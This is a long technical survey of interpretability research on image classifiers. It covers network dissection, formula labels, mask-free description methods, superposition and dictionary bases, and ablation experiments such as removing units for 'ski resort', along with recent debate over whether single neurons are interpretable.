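Their example is unit 483 of the ResNet-18, whose best formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This illustration of how such a formula scores highest uses invented numbers. Suppose a probe dataset has 100,000 pixels and the unit is active on 500 of them. Of those 500, 200 are on water that isn't blue, 20 on blue water, 75 on river that isn't blue, 5 on blue river and 200 elsewhere.

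| Formula | Pixels the formula covers | Pixels shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 500 | 80 | 80 / 920 = 0.09 |
| water | 1,500 | 220 | 220 / 1,780 = 0.12 |
| water OR river | 2,000 | 300 | 300 / 2,200 = 0.14 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 700 | 275 | 275 / 925 = 0.30 |

The last step more than doubles the score, even though it removes 25 pixels where the unit was active, because it also removes 1,275 where the unit was not. The new formula describes the unit better, since the unit is mostly inactive on blue water. But part of the gain comes from size, because IoU favours masks about as large as the unit's own, and "AND NOT" shrinks a large concept.

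The probe pictures are labelled with 1,105 concepts, too many to try every formula, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. At each step, the search extends each of the ten best formulas with every available concept and keeps the ten best results, up to a maximum formula length. It can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas leading to it score poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) makes this objection and reports that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

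The mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099 when formulas could contain up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Some of this rise is automatic, because a higher length limit adds formulas to choose from without removing any. In their comparison of measures, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on different pictures from those used to find it, because a search can fit chance patterns in its own data.

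Unit 106 shows the benefit of formulas more clearly than the average does. Its best single-word label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, volleyball and tennis courts, and baseball fields but excludes football fields and railings, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields, and "bullring" was the closest word available.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. In 50 of the 88 meaningful units, the words were related in meaning, such as kinds of tower. In another 28, the words were unrelated but the images had a visual feature in common. For example, the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" shared vertical rails, which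 nobody had annotated. The other 10 units responded to a narrower version of a known concept, such as water that isn't blue. The researchers made these judgements themselves, without outside raters.

The rails unit also shows the limit of formulas. A formula can combine concepts related to the missing word, but a person still has to look at the pictures and supply "vertical rails". Formulas do separate units that had shared a label. With single words, only 42% of the matched concepts belonged to one unit alone, compared with 97% for formulas of up to three concepts. The increase is less impressive than it looks, because so many formulas are possible that even two units with almost the same behaviour would seldom receive identical ones.

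Mu and Andreas tested one formula more directly. It labels a unit as detecting water that isn't blue. The unit contributes to the scene class "swimming hole", so blue water should weaken that prediction. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks. They picked such examples by hand, so the result shows that a formula can be right but not how often formulas are right.

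### Masks for any word on a list

Formulas still need masks for their component words, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method suits mainly convolutional units. La Rosa and Gilpin replace human-made masks with masks from the word-list segmentation network described above, which assigns each pixel to the most likely word on the user's list. They then run the formula search on these masks.

They designed their method for cases like their bird network, a ResNet50 trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. They labelled 2,048 of its units. The photographs had no human masks available for the relevant features, so they compared three substitutes. The first probed the network with ADE20k and its human masks. The second kept the bird photographs and used a segmentation network limited to the categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The third, their own,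 used a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.052 with ADE20k, 0.029 with the COCO categories and 0.077 with their list.

The COCO version produced labels such as "bird" and "animal", which were correct but of little use. On average, 67% of a unit's active area lay on the labelled concept, but the unit covered only 3% of that concept.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5 on alignment (how many of the concepts appeared in the highlighted areas), precision (how many had the right level of detail) and relevance (how many mattered for the task).

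| Network | Source of the masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human masks | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | COCO categories | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | List of any words | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human masks, on ADE20k | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | COCO categories | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | List of any words | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene network, the free list did about as well as human masks and takes far less labour. For the bird network, the free list was much more relevant, but the COCO version scored higher on alignment. La Rosa and Gilpin think non-experts find it hard to give the label "bird" a low score on a picture of a bird.

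A user can also add missing words to the list. Unit 1 of the scene network got a label built around "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, although the images that activated it suggested shops and shop windows. La Rosa and Gilpin added those words, regenerated the masks and obtained a formula with a higher score. Adding an unsuitable word does little harm to the unit's label, because the search drops words that overlap less than others. However, the higher score isn't independent evidence for the new label, since the user chose the words after looking at the unit's activations. Every pixel is also assigned to a word on the list, so each new word takes pixels from other words and can change the labels of other units. La Rosa and Gilpin say that segmentation networks still need to improve before they can outline patterns reliably.

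### Descriptions without masks

Other methods label units without masks, using either the pictures that activate a unit or a score for each whole picture. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. MILAN trains a small network to write a description of the pictures that activate a unit most. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to write the description. MAIA uses a language model as an agent that can inspect those pictures, edit them or generate new ones before choosing a description. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find the phrase that best matches a unit's activity. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

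To find out which descriptions were best, Oikarinen and colleagues wanted ratings for all pictures, not just those that activated a unit most strongly. They scored each description by the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept. Having three raters check every picture would cost about $600 for a single description of a single unit. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of the pictures, which makes their ratings unreliable for rare concepts. If 10 pictures in 10,000 show a lizard, raters with that error rate will find about nine of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

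The researchers reduced the cost by importance sampling. They mostly showed raters pictures where the unit was active and SigLIP, another model that matches pictures with text, detected the concept, then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection. This cut the number of pictures about thirtyfold. Combining the raters' answers by Bayes' rule, using the known error rate, cut the cost by another factor of five. Together, the two steps reduced the cost of the full comparison from $108,000 to $720. Oikarinen and colleagues checked the procedure on five units with clear concepts, using 300 pictures and nine raters per picture.

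Linear Explanations did best overall in the two vision networks tested, ahead of the methods based on language models. This makes sense because MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect work from the strongest activations, whereas correlation also counts weaker ones. Two of the evaluators, Oikarinen and Weng, had devised Linear Explanations, but they had also helped create Describe-and-Dissect, which did worse.

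Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test a description by giving it to an image generator and feeding the resulting pictures to the network. They then measure the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that push the unit's activation into the top 1% of its usual range. For one unit of a ResNet-18, the rate was 0.98 for pictures made from "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for pictures made from "small round beards", although both descriptions came from the images that activated the unit most strongly.

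Their own method, SIEVE, uses this test to filter out bad descriptions. It first selects units with a clear preference by comparing their strong activations with their median activation. It then clusters the image patches that activate each unit most strongly, uses CLIP to propose concepts for each cluster and keeps the concepts that pass the generated-picture test. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the mean activation rates were as follows.

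| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network dissection | 45% |
| MILAN | 46% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 55–58%, depending on the word list |
| SIEVE | 86% |

Network dissection's labels date from 2017 and are limited to the words in Broden, yet 45% of the pictures generated from them activate the unit strongly enough to reach the top 1%. That is a respectable figure, because only about 1% would do so if the pictures had nothing to do with the units.

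SIEVE's 86% is not directly comparable because Ji and colleagues discard every description with a rate below the initial average, then recompute the average from the rest. Without this verification step the figure is 73%, and without selection and clustering as well it is 46%, the same as MILAN's. Much of SIEVE's advantage therefore comes from withholding doubtful labels. This is useful, since a wrong label does more damage than a missing one, but it leaves some units without a description.

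The test also depends on what the image generator can draw. The rate was 84% for SIEVE and 57% for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, but 75% and 43% on one trained on satellite images. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower rates to generated pictures that look little like real aerial photographs.

A label that is too narrow can also have a high activation rate. If a unit responds to all pets, every picture generated from the word "dog" will activate it, so "dog" will get a perfect score. Raters who look at the pictures that activate the unit most strongly would notice the cats, but they would accept "animal", which is too broad. Generated pictures would reveal that error if they included an animal that isn't a pet, such as a flamingo, because the unit wouldn't respond to it.

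## Do concepts belong to single units or to combinations of units?

A dissection label, whether one word or a formula, always belongs to one unit. Although single units seem natural to label because the network computes them, a combination of units might match a concept better. AlexNet's fifth layer represents each position in a picture with 256 numbers, one from each unit, and these can be added in any proportion. Half of one unit's activation plus a third of another's might follow legs more closely than either unit does.

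The 256 numbers define a point in a space with 256 dimensions. Each unit is an axis of that space, and each weighted mixture of units is a direction in it. The directions chosen to describe the layer's activity form a basis, and the units are only one possible choice.

Zhou and colleagues propose two hypotheses for why single units match concepts. The first is that almost any direction in the space of unit activations would match some concept, and units look special only because researchers happened to look at them. This was the default assumption at the time, because earlier research had found random combinations of high-level units to be as meaningful as the units themselves. The second is that most directions mean little, and training produces an unusual basis in which concepts line up with single units.

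### Mixing two units

Suppose a layer has only two units. Unit A has an activation of 10 for dogs, and unit B has an activation of 10 for cars. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees makes each new axis an equal mixture of A and B.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Sum axis, (A + B)/√2 | Difference axis, (A − B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |

Before the rotation, each unit has one clear label. After it, the difference axis is still high only for dogs, but the sum axis doesn't distinguish dogs from cars, and no axis is high only for cars.

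The network has lost nothing, however. Suppose its score for the class "dog" was 0.5A − 0.2B, which gives 5 for the dog picture and −2 for the car. With a weight of 0.21 on the sum axis and 0.49 on the difference axis, the scores are again 5 and −2. The same trick works for a layer of any size. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for picture $x$, $g$ is the rest of the network and $Q$ is a rotation, then the transposed matrix $Q^T$ undoes the rotation, and

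$$g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$$

gives the same answers from the rotated output $r = Qf(x)$ as $g$ gave from the original. Accuracy therefore can't reveal which basis a network "really" uses.

A random rotation makes a concept harder to detect on a single axis in a layer with 256 units than in a layer with two. Each new axis is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights that have random signs and a typical size of one sixteenth. A dog unit with an activation of 10 therefore changes the value on a new axis by only about 0.6, which the contributions of the other 255 units can easily hide.

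Training may favour the unit axes because the layer replaces negative sums with zero separately for each unit, a step that treats these axes differently from every other direction. The difference axis in the example reaches −7.1, a value that no unit could output after that step.

### The rotation test on AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypotheses on the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. They chose a rotation uniformly at random, applied it to the layer's 256 outputs and dissected the 256 new axes as if they were units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If every direction were equally meaningful, the rotation would have changed which concepts were detected but left their number about the same.

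They also rotated the axes gradually, along the shortest path from the original basis to the rotated one, and the number of detectors shrank as the rotation grew. They then tried ten full rotations on each of two other AlexNets, trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. The scene network lost more detectors, but it also started with more. For most of the five concepts they compared in detail, the best single unit fitted the concept better than the best rotated axis. For heads, the strongest images for a rotated axis looked like a consistent set of heads, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that the match was worse.

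The equation above proves that a rotated layer can support the same accuracy. The researchers also checked that a network can learn from one. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, reset the three fully connected layers at the top and retrained them. Accuracy was 50.3% before the reset. After retraining, it was 51.9% on the original axes and 51.7% on the rotated ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that every direction is equally meaningful. It is weaker evidence that single units are the best place to look for concepts, because a random mixture of 256 units is easy to beat. Carefully chosen mixtures might still do better than single units.

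Training methods can also affect how well units match concepts. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values to a common average and spread within each batch of training pictures, which makes deep networks easier to train. When Zhou and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of the scene AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. The drop probably wasn't due to chance, since three ordinary networks with different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. The researchers guess that normalization evens out differences of scale between units and so lets the axes rotate easily during training, which would spread concepts across units much as their random rotations did.

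They offer this as an intuition, and their ranking of five architectures doesn't settle whether it's right. ResNet, which uses batch normalization, had the most unique detectors, but its last layer is also much wider than AlexNet's. VGG, which doesn't use batch normalization in its standard form, had the most relative to its number of units.

### More concepts than units

The rotation test compares one set of 256 axes with another. If a layer stores more than 256 concepts, neither set has enough axes to give each concept its own. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the leading explanation for polysemantic units, which Mu and Andreas found in about a third of their sample.

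Suppose the layer with two units must also represent boats, and does so by activating both units at 10.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Sum axis | Difference axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Boat | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |

The next layer can recover all three concepts by computing A − B for dogs, B − A for cars and A + B − 10 for boats, and setting negative results to zero. Each result is 10 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. But a dog and a car in the same place would also give A = 10 and B = 10, so the network would detect a boat instead. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

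Unit A now responds equally to dogs and boats, so a label for only one of them leaves out the other. The rotation that made the two-concept layer less clear makes this one clearer, because the sum axis is highest for boats and the difference axis is highest for dogs. Whether single units or mixtures are clearer depends on how the layer arranges its concepts, which can't be determined in advance from the rotation test.

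If concepts share units because a layer has too few, widening the layer should let more concepts have their own. Zhou and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with simple averaging and tripled the fifth layer from 256 units to 768. Accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point, but many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add a significant number. The result fits superposition, since concepts that had shared a unit could now have separate units. It also fits the simpler explanation that a wider layer divides broad concepts into narrower ones, or just has more chances to match a concept on the list.

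The best-known polysemantic unit, unit 55 in layer 4e of the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. By 2023 many researchers had moved away from single units. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued from a study of a small language model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The preference for few entries helps to resolve ambiguity. In the example, 10 and 10 could mean a dog and a car together or a boat alone, and a sparse dictionary would represent them as a boat because that takes only one entry.

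Gorton (2024) brought the technique back to images by applying it to the early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers. At least some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to interpretable features, and the method split some polysemantic neurons into separate features.

### Principal components, dictionaries and virtual units

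A dictionary can be the same size as the layer, as it is with principal components. The first component is the direction that captures the most variation in the layer's activity, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with the neurons of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A relatively small number of components accounted for much of the variation and strongly affected what the network did. In a user study, people found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons.

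Principal components are a rotation of the unit axes, and the 2017 result for the same architecture was that a random rotation destroys labels. The two results are compatible because a rotation fitted to the network's own activity can produce clearer directions than the units. The leading principal components always capture at least as much variation as any other set of the same number of directions, so the real evidence is the user study and the effect on the network. Principal components also have to be perpendicular, so they can't give each concept its own direction if a layer stores more concepts than it has units.

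The most careful comparison with human judges comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They used a ResNet50 and a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, and sampled 80 units from each across many layers. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten elements from the whole layer's activity on those pictures. The method, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates the table $A$ of activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, by a product of two smaller tables:

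$$A \approx Z D^T, \qquad Z \geq 0,\; D \geq 0.$$

Each column of $D$ is an element, a weighted combination of units. $Z$ gives the amount of each element used for each picture. No entry may be negative, so elements can only add up, as activations do. The researchers kept the one of the ten elements that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures and compared it with the original unit.

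Participants then saw nine pictures on the right of the screen that strongly activated the unit or element, and nine on the left for contrast. They had to choose which of two other pictures in the middle shared the pattern on the right. Guessing would be right half the time. Across the experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 answers.

| Network | Contrast pictures | Correct for single units | Correct for dictionary elements |
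|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Those that activate the unit or element least | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If a unit detects fish scales, the pictures that activate it most all show fish, and those that activate it least may all show dogs, so people can pick the fish without noticing the scales. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues looked for contrast pictures from the same or related categories. With this control, the dictionary's lead on ResNet50 grew from about 5 points to 9, although they suspect the control worked only in part.

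The dictionary elements influenced the class scores about as much as the units did, and slightly more in VGG16, so the gain in clarity did not come from choosing directions that barely affect those scores. The elements also became clearer in deeper layers, while the trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant.

Even so, the design somewhat favors the dictionary. The researchers took a unit's strongest pictures, separated them into ten patterns and kept the most common one. If the unit responded to both dogs and boats, the element could show only the dogs, which makes a clearer set of pictures but leaves the response to boats unexplained. The study did not test dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activity at once, which Colin and colleagues name as the next step. Single units also did fairly well, with results about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

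Colin and colleagues also measured how far each dictionary element $d$ is spread over the $p$ units of its layer:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}.$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the element's weights and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An element made of one unit scores 1, and an element spread evenly over all units scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, an element spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. So the elements combine many units in both networks.

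The researchers read the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. That is possible, but a concept can also be spread out because many units respond to it individually. If fifteen units all respond to dogs, as in the 2014 object network, a dog element will include all fifteen even if the layer has enough units to represent each concept separately. The ordering also fits the guess about batch normalization, which ResNet50 uses and the standard VGG16 doesn't, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

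ResNet50 scored 85.1% and VGG16 81.5% when people judged dictionary elements, but the two scored about the same when people judged units. Zhou and colleagues defended their IoU cut-off by pointing to a stable ranking of networks. That ranking may therefore still depend on the decision to count units.

Another approach is to split a unit according to what causes it to activate. *PURE*, a 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues, takes the pictures that activate a polysemantic unit most, traces which units in the layer below were responsible in each case, and groups the pictures by those causes. Each group defines a "virtual" unit, so a unit driven by floppy ears in some pictures and by hulls in others would become two. The explanatory graph also splits a filter, into part patterns. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, PURE's groups were more uniform than groups formed from activations alone, as measured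 with the image-text model CLIP. However, the same concept can have different causes. If a unit for anything pointed received its input from ears in one picture and from a car's bonnet in another, PURE would split it even though it represents a single concept.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata renewed the case for single units in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calling superposition "the wrong explanation" for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car unit famous. Cammarata argues that flaws in the architecture overloaded the late layers, and that weak tools made those layers look more chaotic than they were.

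Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the amount of training data and the model size the same, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata calls the way neurons come to cover several things "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one pattern and branches into neighbouring ones.

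The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the image experiments in more detail. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. Earlier researchers had relied on artificial pictures optimised to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that these pictures filled up with whiskers and fur.

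Cammarata also tested superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader role, rather than the mix of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Features from a sparse autoencoder responded to a range several times as broad as the raw neurons did.

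The V-shape explanation is more convincing than a label invented to cover both cats and cars, because it predicts responses to pictures that contain neither. The shrinking test is suggestive but narrow, because the shrunken layer deals mostly with shapes, and curves at different angles are easy to merge into one sensible category. Cats, lamps and fire engines in a late layer would be harder to merge. Batch normalization, one of the best-known aids to training deep networks, reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, so techniques that help training don't always make units easier to label.

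If Cammarata is right, it makes sense to look for concepts in single units, but Broden's labels, which don't include a V shape, describe those units poorly. Zhou and colleagues had found similar cases in GoogLeNet (another name for the InceptionV1 architecture). In a version trained on scenes, one unit in layer 4e responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. They called such units "concept generalizations".

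Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the conclusion. These objections are mainly about language models, which take up much of the essay.

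### Evidence from language models

Most of the recent quantitative evidence in favour of neurons comes from language models. Each neuron in a language model's MLP blocks multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function and about 7% have two related ones.

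*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, tested a larger set of claims on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, although the paper reports that some are polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A smaller share therefore does not guarantee that the computation is easier to interpret.

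Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model looks polysemantic because it fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the same word, "John", in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than saying neurons respond to one thing.

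Shone and Dunlap studied only language models, and their result would carry over to image networks only if several conditions held. One is that a unit's effect must be interpretable. In a language model, a neuron's output can be translated into words that it makes more or less likely. A convolutional unit also has a fixed effect, given by the weights that the next layer's filters apply to it, but that effect is on other filters. Only units in the last layer feed directly into named classes, as the horse-head unit did in the invented example.

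The network would also need somewhere else to store concepts in superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater. She expects little in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. AlexNet and VGG have no residual stream. Each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so that layer's units have to carry everything. ResNets do have a residual stream, and a unit inside a block may behave differently from a channel of the stream. Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 are therefore more direct evidence for the networks in this literature than tests on language models are.

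### Three ways of keeping score

The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. The invented layers show this if dogs, cars and boats appear in equal numbers of pictures. The rotated axes in the example are also the principal components of both layers.

| | Two concepts, original units | Two concepts, rotated axes | Three concepts, original units | Three concepts, rotated axes |
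|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes whose strongest pictures show one concept only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Variation captured by the best single axis | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

In the layer with two concepts, the units are easier to recognise than the rotated axes, but one rotated axis captures all the variation. Choosing a basis by the variation it captures would therefore favour the axes that make worse labels. With three concepts, the rotated axes are easier to recognise and also capture variation better.

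A third measure is the count of unique detectors. Fifteen dog units add no more to this count than one does, but all fifteen could get a perfect score in the picture test that Colin and colleagues ran. A dictionary could thus give people clearer patterns than the units do while covering fewer concepts. The same network could show both the 80% drop under random rotation and the 9-point lead for dictionary elements.

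A fairer comparison would use one image network, one set of pictures and one word list. It would test the network's units against the same number of principal components and dictionary elements, with randomly rotated axes as a baseline. Researchers would count the distinct labels in each set of directions and show people pictures from the whole range of each direction's activity, including the weaker activations that are missed when people see only the strongest examples.

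## What do labelled units show about the network, and does it use them?

Single units may not be the best basis for describing a layer, but researchers have collected more labels for them than for any other basis. Counting those labels in each layer shows what the network responds to. To find out whether the network uses those units when it names a scene, researchers have to switch units off and see which answers go wrong.

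### From colours to objects

Zhou and colleagues sorted the units of the scene-trained AlexNet by kind of concept, including only units whose human descriptions had passed the raters' check.

| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
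| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colours and textures account for 96% of these units in the first layer and 18% in the fifth. Object units increase from 2 in the first layer to 114 in the fifth, 59% of that layer's total. The change is gradual. Objects are already the largest group in the third layer, and the fourth has more texture units than any other.

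The VGG-16 trained on Places365 that Bau and colleagues dissected in 2020 follows a similar order. The last of its 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3, matches the most object classes, while the number of parts peaks two layers earlier, in conv5_1.

| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of object classes nearly doubles within two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly. We would expect this if the later layer built objects from parts, but a difference of three parts is weak evidence. In addition, most of the parts on the 2020 list are artificial, such as the top half of a bed. The peak in parts at conv5_1 therefore doesn't show that units for legs and wheels come just before units for horses and cars.

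### What changes the list

The number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer depends on both architecture and training data. Zhou and colleagues found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally had more, and widening AlexNet's fifth layer also added detectors up to a point. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than the same architectures trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

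The training task has an even clearer effect. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from a task built from the pictures themselves, such as reassembling a cut-up image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, whereas a ResNet18 trained to write captions developed many object detectors. The researchers conclude that units learn to represent whatever the task requires.

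They also tested how labels change with the task by taking an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continuing its training on Places365. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units began detecting horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pasture and corral. For all but 8 of the 117 units that changed, the new concept looked somewhat like the old one, most often in shape or texture. So a unit's label reflects the network's earlier training as well as its current task.

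Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that networks with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising 40 human actions in other researchers' pictures. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that these networks also differ in depth and total number of units. A larger network could have more detectors and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

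Like the looser kind of hierarchy, none of these counts shows whether any part unit in conv5_1 feeds any object unit in conv5_3, because IoU compares each unit with the image, not with other units.

Finding the links between labelled units takes a further measurement. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label neurons using an image-text model, then calculate how much each labelled group of neurons depends on groups in the layer below. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the class "ox" depends on a neuron labelled "long fur", which in turn depends on a grass concept one layer down. The researchers infer that the neuron responds to long-furred animals on green grass, although its label leaves out the grass.

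### Can a correct label be beside the point?

A unit could be active only on snow while the weights that read its output are all close to zero. The label "snow" would be accurate, but the unit would have almost no effect on the network's decisions.

Freiesleben bases his main objection to network dissection on this gap. He argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, which he calls coactivation. It must also have the concept's functional role, meaning that removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. Network dissection's IoU score tests only coactivation.

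He looks for evidence that labelled units have a functional role in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind network dissection, and finds the results unconvincing. Removing a unit has little effect on overall accuracy. By his reading, it lowers accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

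That inference is doubtful. If 37 units do the same job, removing one should make little difference, because 36 remain. Removing all 37 could have an effect many times larger, which only an experiment that removes whole groups can measure.

### Taking the ski resort apart

Bau and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020 on the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 described above. They removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. They then tested how well the network could tell each of the 365 scene classes from all the others, scoring the answers as in the airplane test, so guessing scores 50%.

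The researchers first removed each of the 512 units individually and ranked them by how much each removal damaged the network's recognition of a given class. They ranked the units on training pictures and ran the final test on pictures the network had not seen, so the results don't just reflect chance patterns in the test set. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers then removed units in groups.

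| Units left in conv5_3 | "Ski resort" against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network seldom mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. It would recognise about 28% after losing four units, and about 7% after losing twenty units, which make up less than 4% of the layer.

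The last row shows that with only these twenty units, the network keeps most of its ability to pick out ski resorts but can do almost nothing else.

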